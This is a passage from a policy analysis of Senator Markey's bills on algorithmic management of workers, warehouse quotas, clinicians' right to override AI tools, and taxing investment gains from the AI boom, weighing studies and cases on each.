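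Employers couldn't predict workers' emotions "unrelated to the work". Testimony published by House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats describes software that evaluates workers by their facial expression, tone of voice and pitch. This clause would stop an employer from using such software to guess whether someone was unhappy at home, but perhaps not whether a call center worker was getting impatient with a customer.

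Workers could see their data within 30 days of asking for it and have errors corrected. After a decision based on the data, they would have at least a week to compare their own records with combined figures for similar workers and ask the employer to reconsider, though the employer wouldn't have to change the decision.

The ban on selling data is simple, but the rule on sharing it with contractors would cause problems. Workers would have to opt in to "each instance" of sharing, so a company with 500 employees that sends data to an outside payroll firm every two weeks would need 13,000 consents a year. If a worker refused, the company might have to process that person's pay itself. Markey could exempt routine payroll and benefits work without weakening the protection against surveillance.

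The bill would generally bar employers from transferring data to third parties, but its definition of a third party leaves out government entities. An employer could therefore volunteer location records to a federal agency without breaking this rule.

### When would a warehouse quota be illegal?

The Warehouse Worker Protection Act wouldn't ban quotas in general, although Senator Hawley's office's *Hawley, Markey Reintroduce Warehouse Worker Protection Act* describes it as prohibiting "the use of speed quotas". Companies could keep quotas that met the conditions in the text from the U.S. Congress. A quota couldn't:

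- measure output over less than a day
- prevent workers from taking breaks, using the bathroom or following safety rules
- count break time against them
- discourage them from using their labor rights

A target of 100 packages an hour would be illegal, but a target of 1,000 in a ten-hour shift would not automatically be. Both require the same average speed, but the daily target would let a worker slow down when her back hurt and catch up later, and a manager couldn't discipline her for one slow hour.

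The bill would also require a paid 15-minute break for every four hours of work. Workers on a ten-hour shift would get two breaks. If they had no such breaks before, a company would have to lower its target of 1,000 by about 5 percent to keep the pace between breaks the same.

The bill sets no maximum work speed. A worker or inspector could show that a daily target was too high only by proving that it interfered with breaks, safety rules or another protected right. The Labor Department would have four years to issue a standard on strains and similar injuries, and that standard might include slower work. Congress repealed an earlier federal standard of this kind in 2001.

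Companies would have to give workers a written description of each quota, how the company monitors it and what happens to those who miss it. They couldn't punish anyone solely for ranking below coworkers, or for idle minutes that software continuously counted. If a worker faced discipline over a quota, a human representative would give her a copy of the data at her workstation.

### Who is covered, and who would enforce the bills?

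| | No Robot Bosses Act | Stop Spying Bosses Act | Warehouse Worker Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers | Those with at least 11 workers, and public agencies | Those with at least 11 workers, and public agencies | Those with more than 200 warehouse employees |
| People protected | Workers and applicants; the House text includes contractors | Employees, contractors and applicants | Warehouse employees with a quota |
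| Federal enforcement | Labor Department | Labor Department | Labor Department and FTC |
| Others who could sue | Workers, unions, state attorneys general and privacy regulators | The same, but unions only over workers' access to their data and retaliation | Workers |
| Main penalties per violation | Damages of $5,000 to $20,000, doubled if willful or repeated | The same, but at most $500 per worker for a first failure to disclose | Fine of up to $76,987, or ten times that if willful or repeated |

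All three bills would stop employers from using contracts signed before a dispute to force workers into private arbitration. This could matter a good deal to Flex drivers, since Bloomberg reports that challenging a dismissal in arbitration cost them $200 and few tried. But drivers could still sue only over a violation, and none of the bills generally requires employers to have a good reason for dismissing someone.

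The Labor Department would need many more staff to answer these complaints. Markey's version of the No Robot Bosses Act would authorize $100 million a year for ten years.

### What would have changed for Normandin?

| Bill | Would it cover him? | What could have been different |
|---|---|---|
| No Robot Bosses Act | Yes, under the House definition | A warning or explanation, an appeal to a qualified person, and a human manager if he asked for one |
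| Stop Spying Bosses Act | Yes; it explicitly includes "deactivating" a worker | He could have seen his delivery data, added why he was late and compared himself with other drivers |
| Warehouse Worker Protection Act | Apparently not, because he was a contractor who worked mostly outside the warehouse | Nothing |

Amazon's records of late deliveries may have been accurate, so Normandin's best argument would have been that they were incomplete. He could have asked Amazon to add the locked gates and the broken locker to the records. Amazon might still have dismissed him, but somebody would have had to consider his explanation first.

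The right to see data might have helped another Flex driver, Neddra Lira, even more. She got an email on 1 October calling her one of Amazon's best delivery partners. A day later Amazon told her she had broken its terms of service, but never told her how. She stopped paying her mortgage, and a lender repossessed her car.

A trial with real drivers, as part of the evaluation before use, might also have caught a flaw in the original system before it lowered anyone's rating. A former insider told Bloomberg that the designers had given drivers too little time to reach the delivery station and fixed this only after ratings fell widely.

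Bloomberg interviewed 15 Amazon Flex drivers, four of whom said the company had wrongly dismissed them. Amazon called such complaints anecdotal. The article is good evidence that these dismissals can go badly wrong, but it can't show how often they do.

### How common is this software, and does it do harm?

Automated management is common in the United States. Milanez and colleagues surveyed more than 6,000 firms in six countries for the OECD's *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (2025) and found that 90 percent of the American firms used at least one program to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with 40 percent in Japan. These programs include ordinary scheduling tools, so the figure doesn't show how many employers let software fire people. Most managers thought the tools improved their decisions, but nearly two-thirds had at least one concern, such as unclear responsibility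 for mistakes or difficulty following the software's logic.

In a 2023 survey by the American Psychological Association, 51 percent of workers said they knew their employer monitored them with technology. Of those workers, 56 percent typically felt tense or stressed at work, compared with 40 percent of other workers. Monitoring may not cause the whole gap, because monitored workers may have more stressful jobs.

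Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples of workers and found a small correlation between electronic monitoring and stress (0.11, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The correlation between monitoring and performance was practically zero (-0.01), which is evidence against some employers' assumption that watching people makes them work better.

But monitoring works in some cases, which the average does not show. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) studied 392 restaurants that introduced software to detect theft by staff. Theft fell by 22 percent and revenue rose by about 7 percent, apparently because workers changed their behavior. A law that allows monitoring for specific purposes fits this evidence better than a general ban would.

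**Injuries.** The agenda attributes higher injury rates to workplace software that puts efficiency first, citing a policy paper by the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group. The best-documented case is Amazon, whose warehouses recorded over 30 percent more injuries than the industry average in 2023, according to a December 2024 report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate labor committee. The staff also described an internal Amazon study that linked faster work to injuries. Amazon replied that the study was flawed and that a later review had found no such link.

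Workers' own accounts are worse. In a 2023 survey of 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers by Gutelius and Pinto at the University of Illinois Chicago, 41 percent said they had been injured on the job there. The researchers recruited people through online ads, which may have attracted workers with complaints.

Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots. Robots were associated with about 40 percent fewer severe injuries but 77 percent more minor ones. This fits the idea that robots take over some dangerous lifting while the remaining work becomes faster and more repetitive. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quotas, because robots change almost everything about the job.

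The evidence for limiting quotas is decent but relies too heavily on one company. Markey's bill could improve it by requiring the Labor Department to inspect employers whose injury rate, at one site or overall, is at least 1.5 times the industry average. Amazon's overall rate in 2023 was about 1.3 times the average, too low to require an inspection, but the rates at some of its warehouses might have been high enough.

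### What have the states done?

California's warehouse quota law took effect in January 2022, and New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have since passed similar ones. These laws require large warehouse employers to disclose quotas in writing, and they ban quotas that prevent workers from taking breaks or following safety rules. Markey's bill would also ban targets measured over less than a day and let federal inspectors enter warehouses. It would leave stricter state laws in place.

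In 2024 California's labor commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for 59,017 violations at two warehouses, mostly because it had not given workers written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed, arguing that it had no fixed quotas and judged workers partly against their peers. Markey's bill addresses that argument by defining a quota to include implied targets and comparisons between workers.

California fined Amazon $100 for each of the 59,017 violations. At Markey's maximum penalty for a first offense, the same violations could cost $4.5 billion. The Labor Department would be very unlikely to seek that much for missing paperwork, so the maximum gives a company little idea of what it would owe.

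The fine shows that a disclosure law can expose hidden targets, but not whether people now work more slowly or get hurt less often. To find out, researchers would need to compare injury rates at similar warehouses in states with and without these laws, before and after the laws took effect.

California's legislature passed its own "No Robo Bosses" bill, SB 7, in 2025, but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. If an employer relied primarily on software, a person would have had to review its output along with other relevant information, such as personnel records or a manager's evaluation. Markey's Senate bill lacks a test like this.

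Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. He agreed that such systems can harm workers, but objected to notice requirements for businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" and to limits on useful software that he considered too broad. He also wanted to see how new state privacy rules on automated decisions worked before adding another law.

His first objection applies at least as strongly to Markey's bill, which covers more kinds of decisions and sets minimum damages of $5,000 for many violations, compared with SB 7's $500 penalty. His last objection is weaker at the federal level, since most workers have no such privacy rules to rely on. Bills on worker data and automated decisions have also come before the Massachusetts Legislature, and the Minnesota Legislature has considered one on monitoring and employment decisions.

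### What employers object to, and how unions reply

Employers' lawyers have focused on how much the No Robot Bosses Act would cover. Epstein Becker Green's *More Details Emerge About the No Robot Bosses Act* points out that the 2023 version's definition of an automated decision system isn't limited to AI. The current House text still includes software that uses any amount of computation just to collect data, and it treats "any information" from that software as an output.

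Read literally, this definition could cover an electronic time clock. A restaurant with 12 workers would then need an independent discrimination test every year before using the clock to calculate their pay. Markey and Bonamici surely don't intend this. The Senate definition is somewhat better because it focuses on scores, rankings, recommendations and the like, but it also includes simple metrics.

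The Employer Handbook's *The No Robot Bosses Act* calls the House bill "sweeping". The bill's duties would be especially awkward for a small business that bought its software, because the vendor may refuse to reveal how the program works. As with the AI Civil Rights Act, Congress could let small employers rely on the vendor's testing. The Senate bill already gives developers some of this work.

Drivers and companies couldn't easily tell what the right to a human manager covers, because the House bill doesn't define management by software. If a Flex driver opted out, a person might have to assign all his routes, or might only have to judge his performance. The second reading would be much cheaper and would have dealt with most of Normandin's complaint.

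Unions reply that ordinary workers have no other way to get these protections. Dan Mauer of the Communications Workers of America says union members are bargaining for limits on this software, but "all workers need protection" from systems that can end a career without due process, according to Senator Markey's office. Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union. Ridhi Shetty of the Center for Democracy & Technology argues that much of the harm comes from practices workers don't know about, so disclosure is valuable in itself. This argument is convincing in a case like Lira's, where the accusation itself was secret.

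The public also seems to support limits on AI in hiring. *No Robot Bosses Act of 2025* (2025), from Representative Bonamici's office, cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 71 percent of Americans opposed letting AI make the final hiring decision. Far fewer would probably object to a program that schedules shifts, but the bill treats the two in much the same way. Stricter rules for dismissals than for schedules would address many of the employers' complaints and keep the protections that workers need most.

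### Job losses

None of the three bills would stop an employer from replacing workers with AI, the other threat the agenda names in its chapter on work. The Senate's No Robot Bosses Act would create a duty to bargain over systems that make or inform decisions about workers. A hospital would have to bargain over software that scores its receptionists, but this duty wouldn't cover a chatbot that replaces them.

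Other senators have started by seeking data on AI's effects on work. *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, describes a bill to collect better information, based on the view that AI is so far mainly changing jobs rather than eliminating them. According to The Employer Handbook, another proposal would make employers report how many jobs AI creates and eliminates.

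Markey's bills could speed up automation in some places. Slower quotas, longer breaks and more paperwork would make human workers more expensive compared with robots. The effect might be small, since Amazon was already adding robots without these rules, and savings from fewer injuries would offset some of the added expense. But warehouse companies would still have to consider that expense when deciding whether to hire or automate.

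## When could a nurse or doctor overrule an AI system?

Under the Right to Override Act, a nurse or doctor could overrule an AI system whenever she judged it appropriate for the patient, as long as her license let her make that decision. Her employer couldn't punish her for it. The Act would also apply to health insurers, but only an insurer's own staff could overrule its software, so a patient's doctor would get no new power to reverse a denied claim.

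### What employers would have to allow

The bill covers anyone who employs or pays a licensed health professional, from a hospital chain to a school nurse's office, with no exemption for small practices. It protects doctors who admit patients to a hospital that doesn't employ them, and insurance staff who decide whether a plan will pay for treatment.

The software needn't use machine learning. A program that follows published clinical guidelines counts if it produces a recommendation or prediction, so the Act would probably cover an old-fashioned drug-interaction warning as well as a chatbot that suggests diagnoses.

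An employer that uses such software would have to:

- adopt a policy that keeps the software from replacing professionals' independent judgment and lets them override it "in a timely manner"
- tell staff about the software and train them in its limits and in when to override it
- set up a committee, with any union represented and at least as many non-managers as managers, to review the policy every quarter
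- keep data about each person's overrides private, except when explaining a decision to a patient or in legal proceedings

The ban on retaliation covers dismissal, a worse schedule, a bad performance review or the loss of admitting privileges. The Labor Department could fine an employer up to $76,987 per violation, or ten times that for repeat violations. Workers could also sue over retaliation. The Department of Health and Human Services would enforce the rules on policies and training, and state attorneys general could enforce the whole Act.

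The right to override depends on the professional's own judgment, and the Act doesn't require that judgment to be reasonable. A nurse who wrongly dismissed ten alerts in a month would have a good defense against discipline if she had sincerely believed each decision was right for the patient. Her hospital could argue that it was punishing poor care, not the overrides, but the two would be hard to separate.

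### The sepsis alert in Sacramento

Senator Markey's agenda mentions a cancer nurse, Melissa Beebe of UC Davis Medical Center, who acted on a false alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Her account comes from a 2023 Wall Street Journal article that Markey's office cites, as summarized in Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*. Beebe was sure the algorithm had failed to account for her patient's leukemia, and the blood test for sepsis was negative. She said she needed a physician's approval to skip the test and risked discipline if she was wrong.

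UC Davis gave the Journal a different account, saying that the protocol was recommended but not required, and that nurses face no discipline for an override unless it is "blatantly against standards of care". The agenda leaves this out. Both accounts could be honest, since a nurse may feel bound by a rule that managers regard as advice. The Act's requirement to explain the policy to staff would help reduce that misunderstanding.

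It is less clear whether Beebe could have skipped the test without asking a physician. If her license let her make that decision, the Act would seem to forbid the hospital from requiring approval. If the blood test was a physician's standing order, she would have been overruling the physician as well as the software, and the Act doesn't address that.

National Nurses United, a union, surveyed 1,042 nurses, and 24 percent said AI had prompted them to make choices they thought were bad for patients. Of those, 31 percent weren't allowed to override it and 34 percent needed permission to do so. Together, these two groups were about 16 percent of all the nurses surveyed. The union campaigns on this issue, so the figure may be too high for nurses in general.

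### Why most sepsis alerts are wrong

Sepsis is uncommon, so even a fairly good program will produce many more false alarms than correct ones. The negative test therefore doesn't show that the alert was useless.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a widely used program on 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system. Sepsis occurred in 2.9 percent of visits. At one possible alert setting, the program caught 82.4 percent of the sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 19.3 percent of the other visits (its false-alarm rate). For 10,000 visits, that works out as follows:

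| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 239 | 51 | 290 |
| No sepsis | 1,874 | 7,836 | 9,710 |
| **Total** | **2,113** | **7,887** | **10,000** |

About 11 percent of the alerts (239 of 2,113) are right, but a patient with an alert is about 17 times as likely to have sepsis as one without. Dutta and colleagues cite research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4 percent rise in deaths, so a blood test may be sensible even when the alert is probably wrong.

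Whether overrides help depends on how well nurses can tell correct alerts from false ones. If nurses dismissed half of the false alarms and 5 percent of the correct alerts, they would spare 937 patients a needless test and delay treatment for 12 patients with sepsis. If they dismissed half of all alerts at random, they would spare the same 937 but delay treatment for about 120.

Sepsis programs have improved since Beebe's case. Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* found that the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it only 65 percent of the time, compared with 76 to 83 percent in Epic's own tests. Guessing would achieve 50 percent.

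*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version at four health systems, where it did much better, at 82 to 92 percent. But with the alert set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis. When the program was right, its warning typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, which is a good reason not to dismiss alerts lightly. More than 100 health care organizations were still using the first version in August 2025.

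### Clinicians who follow bad advice

A right to override helps only if clinicians notice that the software is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had 105 physicians treat 60 imaginary patients with an imaginary drug. An AI system had labeled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent recovered without it.

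The physicians saw the result after each patient but didn't learn to ignore the labels. They gave the drug to 89 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 percent of the others, and rated it as more effective in the first group. But they had no other information about each patient when deciding, while a doctor in practice would have the patient's history and symptoms.

In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study of mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected about one in six of the correct ones. The training the Act requires might reduce both kinds of mistake, but a legal right to disagree wouldn't by itself.

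### When the AI is better than the doctor

The most serious objection to a broad right to override AI is that clinicians may replace correct answers with wrong ones. Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and three coauthors argued in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026 that AI working alone will soon provide better care than doctors, including doctors who use AI, in many kinds of medical thinking. They expect human checking to make such care worse, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

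They rely partly on a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Several medical studies fit this pattern:

- **Diagnosis.** In a 2024 trial that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, doctors scored 74 percent on written cases without AI and 76 percent with GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.
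- **X-rays.** An AI system beat most of 227 radiologists at reading chest X-rays, but giving them its results brought no average improvement because they gave its advice too little weight, according to the *Third annual transplant AI symposium*.
- **Ear disease.** In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians' first diagnosis from an image differed from the AI's in 499 cases. When they accepted the AI's diagnosis, they were right 96 percent of the time. When they rejected it, they were right only 32 percent of the time. Even professors were right in only 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected it.

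The ear study is especially relevant because it directly measures what happens when clinicians overrule AI. The objection has also become stronger, since GPT-4 is now old and newer models are much more capable. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an AI model outperformed doctors at diagnosis, including with real emergency patients, in a study published in *Science* in April 2026.

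Two of the JAMA authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI health company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Their interest is a reason to check their choice of studies carefully, but it doesn't make the results wrong.

### The reply

In other cases, overriding the software helps. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI system's advice with the treatment that 6,928 sepsis patients had received. The AI's choices looked better overall, but they had no advantage in some kinds of complex case.

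They then gave complex cases to 228 critical care physicians and had a panel of experts rate the decisions. Physicians who saw a single AI recommendation chose the best treatment 56 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for physicians without AI, though the difference could be due to chance. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have chosen the best treatment only 32 percent of the time. They often adjusted bad advice, for example by changing the amount of fluid, instead of accepting or ignoring it.

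This is strong evidence against forcing doctors to follow software's recommendations in difficult cases. It doesn't contradict the JAMA essay, because the AI did worse than the physicians in these cases, and the 106 experiments are also evidence for human involvement when people are better at the task.

Designing the AI system for collaboration may also avoid much of the loss. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians scored 75 percent without AI and 82 to 85 percent with such a system. The AI alone scored 87 percent, which was not significantly better than clinicians using the system.

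Sumant Ranji, a physician, replies instead that most of the studies measure tasks such as choosing a diagnosis, often with simulated patients, and that better scores don't always lead to better health. He notes in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that in a trial in Kenyan clinics, AI improved clinicians' records of diagnoses and treatment plans but didn't reduce treatment failures. His warning is fair, but the trial tested AI as an assistant, so it can't show how AI would do alone.

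John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, argues that practicing medicine involves more than performing diagnostic tests, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). He is right, but a patient with a rare disease still needs the correct diagnosis.

The evidence therefore supports making the right to override depend on the software and the task. Markey's bill would give a nurse the same right to override a sepsis alarm that is usually wrong as a program that reads scans better than specialists do. Congress could let hospitals require a quick second opinion before anyone overrides a system that has outperformed clinicians at the same task with real patients.

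The rule on override data would also hinder improvement. Hospitals could study how well the software performs, but the ban on sharing data about individuals might keep a quality team from finding a doctor who keeps rejecting correct warnings. Markey has a good reason for the ban, since managers could use the same data to pressure people who disagree with the software. Letting the team use the data for training but not discipline would serve both purposes.

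### The risk of a malpractice suit

The Act would protect a doctor from her employer but not from a malpractice suit, and a patient's lawyer could use the record of her override as evidence.

Researchers used mock juries to test the legal risk of disagreeing with AI, as Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged, and 73 percent of jurors sided with the patient. In a second case, about a missed lung cancer, 79 percent did. Jurors were less likely to side with the patient when the AI had agreed with the radiologist, or when they learned how often the AI made mistakes. Doctors who know this may order extra scans to protect themselves, even if they have a legal right to override the AI.

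In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield doctors from liability when AI products harm patients. A full shield would go too far if it covered doctors who carelessly ignored a correct warning. A narrower California bill would stop companies that develop or use AI from defending themselves by blaming a health worker for not overriding it, according to a legislative analysis.

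### When an insurer's software denies a claim

In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving the hospital. They alleged that the company used it to cut off payment for nursing home care that doctors considered necessary, and disciplined employees who departed from the program's estimates. UnitedHealth said the program was a guide and didn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but let the families argue that the company had broken its contract, which promised that clinical staff would make decisions.

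The families also alleged that patients won more than 90 percent of their appeals against denials, but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to about 20 appeals and 18 reversals. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 90 percent figure doesn't show how often the program was wrong overall. But an insurer that faces so few appeals has little financial reason to avoid wrong denials.

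Markey's bill would address the alleged discipline. An insurance nurse could approve a longer stay than the program predicted, and the company couldn't punish her for it. But if she agreed with the program, the patient would have no right under the bill to another reviewer and couldn't sue over the insurer's override policy.

As with the dismissals of delivery drivers, having a human reviewer doesn't guarantee a real review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of a program called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI, and that it sped up payment for routine tests. The bill's definition might still cover PxDx, and a 1.2-second review would be hard to defend as independent judgment. Either the Department of Health and Human Services or a state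 would have to bring the case.

Existing rules require human review of many coverage denials. Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of Medicare, have had to consider each patient's circumstances since January 2024, and a qualified health professional must review any denial made on medical grounds. Since January 2025, California has barred insurers from letting AI alone deny care as medically unnecessary. Arizona, Texas, Maryland and Nebraska have passed related laws.

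State insurance laws generally don't apply to health plans in which employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves, and these plans cover most Americans with insurance from work. Federal rules require such plans to consult a health professional when a patient appeals a denial based on medical judgment, but not before the first denial. Markey's bill would cover the companies that run these plans if they employ health professionals to review claims. It would not require a professional to review every denial, so a patient could still get an initial denial that no doctor or nurse had seen.

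## Why does an AI agenda include a tax on investment income?

Senator Markey expects the profits from AI to go mostly to people who own shares, and the United States taxes gains on shares more lightly than high wages. In the agenda, his office argues that AI depends on workers, customers and public infrastructure, while a few founders, executives and early investors could get "extraordinary windfalls". The Equal Tax Act, which does not mention AI, would raise the tax on investment income for people who make more than $1 million a year.

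### Who has gained so far

In July, Markey's office wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were moving toward stock market listings, with possible valuations of up to $1 trillion. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, began trading on 19 November. It sold its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (The Business Times, 2026, *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion*). OpenAI is still private. It reportedly raised $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and plans to list in 2027 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

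Anthropic went public during a steep fall in AI shares. Between 6 October and 20 November, the chipmaker Nvidia lost 47.5 percent of its value and the Nasdaq index 17.9 percent, according to Bomey's *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026). On 4 December Nvidia fell 7.8 percent in a day, amid reports that OpenAI's revenue was nearly 20 percent below its internal target, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Anthropic did better, and its shares traded above $110 on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

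The agenda was right that the gains would be large and concentrated. Anthropic's seven founders each hold shares worth about $20 billion, and each sold about $280 million more in the listing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*). The company's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over*). In January, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society".

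But the Equal Tax Act would not directly tax much of this wealth. Amazon and Google together own stakes in Anthropic worth about $316 billion, more than twice the value of the founders' stakes, and the bill doesn't change corporate tax. It would tax any of that money only when wealthy shareholders of Amazon and Google sold their own shares or received dividends.

Employees also already pay ordinary income tax rates on much of their gain. Anthropic's staff held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91 (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*). With most kinds of option, a worker who bought a share for $2.91 when it was worth $83 would owe tax on the difference, about $80, as wages. The lower investment rates would apply only to any later rise in the share's value.

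The bill would therefore matter most to founders, early investors and venture capital fund managers. Fund managers receive part of their pay as a share of the fund's profits, known as carried interest, and often pay tax on this share at the lower rates for investment income.

### What the bill would change

| Tax rule | Today | Under the Equal Tax Act |
|---|---|---|
| Lower rates on long-term capital gains (profits on assets owned for more than a year) and most dividends | At most 20 percent, compared with up to 37 percent on wages | Lower rates only on gains and dividends that fit under $1 million of total taxable income |
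| Stepped-up basis, which resets an asset's cost for tax purposes to its value when the owner dies | Nobody ever pays income tax on the growth before the death | A death or gift counts as a sale, and the first $1 million of gain at death is free of tax |
| Like-kind exchange, a swap of one investment property for another | The investor can put off the tax on the gain | The investor can put off tax on at most $500,000 of gain a year and $1 million in a lifetime, with exceptions |
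| Pass-through deduction, for owners of businesses that don't pay corporate tax | Owners can deduct up to 20 percent of their business income | The deduction applies to at most the first $1 million of income |

The $1 million threshold in the first row counts everything a person earns in a year. So a shopkeeper who sold her business for a $5 million profit, after 30 years on a modest income, would pay the top rate on most of that profit. The threshold also doesn't rise with inflation, although the $1 million exclusion at death does.

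A business owner with $3 million of profit and no other income can currently deduct up to $600,000, which saves her $222,000 at the top rate. Under the bill, she could deduct at most $200,000 and save $74,000. The lower limit would hardly affect the founders of Anthropic or OpenAI, because both companies are corporations.

Markey's summaries make some of these rules sound broader or kinder than they are:

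- Senator Markey's office (2026) describes exclusions of up to $1 million in gains "at the time of gift or death". The bill gives that exclusion only at death. For gifts, it exempts only the small yearly amount that the gift tax already ignores, currently $19,000 per recipient.
- The office promises to protect family farms and small businesses. The bill would exempt half of their gains above $1 million if the heirs kept them going for ten years, but it defines a family business as real estate. A bakery's building could qualify, but not its ovens or its shares.
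- The lifetime limit on like-kind exchanges doesn't apply to an investor who swaps a property for one with "the same specific purpose". An investor could probably keep swapping apartment buildings for other apartment buildings without any limit.

### An example: a founder with $10 million of shares

Suppose a founder owns shares that cost her almost nothing and are now worth $10 million. She has held them for years. Her taxable salary is $1 million, so the whole gain would be above the bill's threshold. The table leaves out state taxes and a 3.8 percent federal surtax on investment income.

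| What she does | Present law | Equal Tax Act |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the shares | She pays $2 million (20% of $10 million) | She pays $3.7 million (37% of $10 million) |
| Gives them to her son, who sells them at once | He pays about $2 million | She pays about $3.7 million |
| Keeps them until she dies and leaves them to her son, who sells them at once | No income tax | Her estate pays $3.33 million (37% of $9 million) |
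| Leaves them to her husband, who keeps them | No income tax | No income tax until he sells, gives them away or dies |
| Leaves them to charity | No income tax | No income tax |

The surtax would add $380,000 to the tax on a sale under either law, which makes the real top rates 23.8 and 40.8 percent.

The third row shows a strong reason for wealthy people not to sell. A founder who needs cash can borrow against her shares instead. The loan isn't taxed, because it isn't income, and she can leave both the shares and the debt to her heirs. Supporters call this "buy, borrow, die" (Patriotic Millionaires, *The Equal Tax Act*). The bill wouldn't tax the loans, so she could still put off the tax for decades, but her family could no longer avoid it altogether.

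Her estate could pay the tax in up to five annual installments, at less than half the usual interest rate, if the shares were not actively traded. That would help the heirs of an OpenAI founder today, because private shares are hard to sell. An Anthropic founder's heirs wouldn't qualify, but they could sell their shares on the Nasdaq.

Some founders would pay nothing on a $10 million sale under either current law or the Equal Tax Act. Since the 1990s, Congress has let people exclude part of their gain on shares they got directly from a small company and held for several years. The limit is now usually at least $10 million per company, or $15 million for shares issued since July 2025. The Equal Tax Act leaves this rule alone, which is odd for a bill that Markey presents as a way to tax the AI boom, though the exclusion would make little difference to someone with billions.

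For the largest fortunes, the main objection is the combined burden of income tax and estate tax. The estate tax takes 40 percent of what a person leaves above $15 million. If a founder died with $20 billion of shares, her estate would first pay 37 percent in income tax under the bill, then 40 percent of nearly all the rest, for a total of about 62 percent, or 64 percent with the surtax. Few would pay that much, because many rich families use trusts to reduce their estate tax. The bill would make trusts less useful for avoiding income tax by treating shares as sold when they are moved into most kinds of trust, and after every 30 years that a trust holds them.

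Gifts to charity would remain exempt. All seven Anthropic founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. If they do, the bill would apply to about $28 billion of their $142 billion. But the pledge is voluntary and can be revoked (Canelakes, *'Voluntary, revocable'*, 2026). The exemption also covers private foundations, so a founder could give shares to one and let her family decide how to spend the money.

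### How much money would it raise?

Markey's one-page summary estimates that the bill would raise over $300 billion in ten years, without naming who made the estimate. That is about half a percent of federal revenue over that period. The figure is plausible, since the Treasury estimated in 2021 that a very similar plan from President Biden would raise about $322 billion over ten years.

Economists disagree mainly about how many investors would respond to higher rates by not selling. The surtax would raise the top rate from 23.8 to 40.8 percent. The government would collect more from sales by people above the threshold unless those sales fell by more than 42 percent.

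Investors certainly time their sales around tax changes. In 1986, when they knew that the top rate would rise from 20 to 28 percent the next year, the gains they reported nearly doubled, then fell sharply in 1987. Markey's bill would give them a similar chance to sell early, because it would apply only to tax years that begin after 2026. It would not cover the shares that Anthropic's founders sold in November, on which each founder would have owed about $48 million more at the higher rate.

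The long-term response matters more, and estimates of it differ. Government economists have often assumed that revenue peaks at around 30 percent, because above that rate investors hold on to too many assets. Agersnap and Zidar (2021) studied changes in state taxes and put the peak between 38 and 47 percent. Under Markey's bill, a founder in California would pay about 54 percent including state tax, above even that range.

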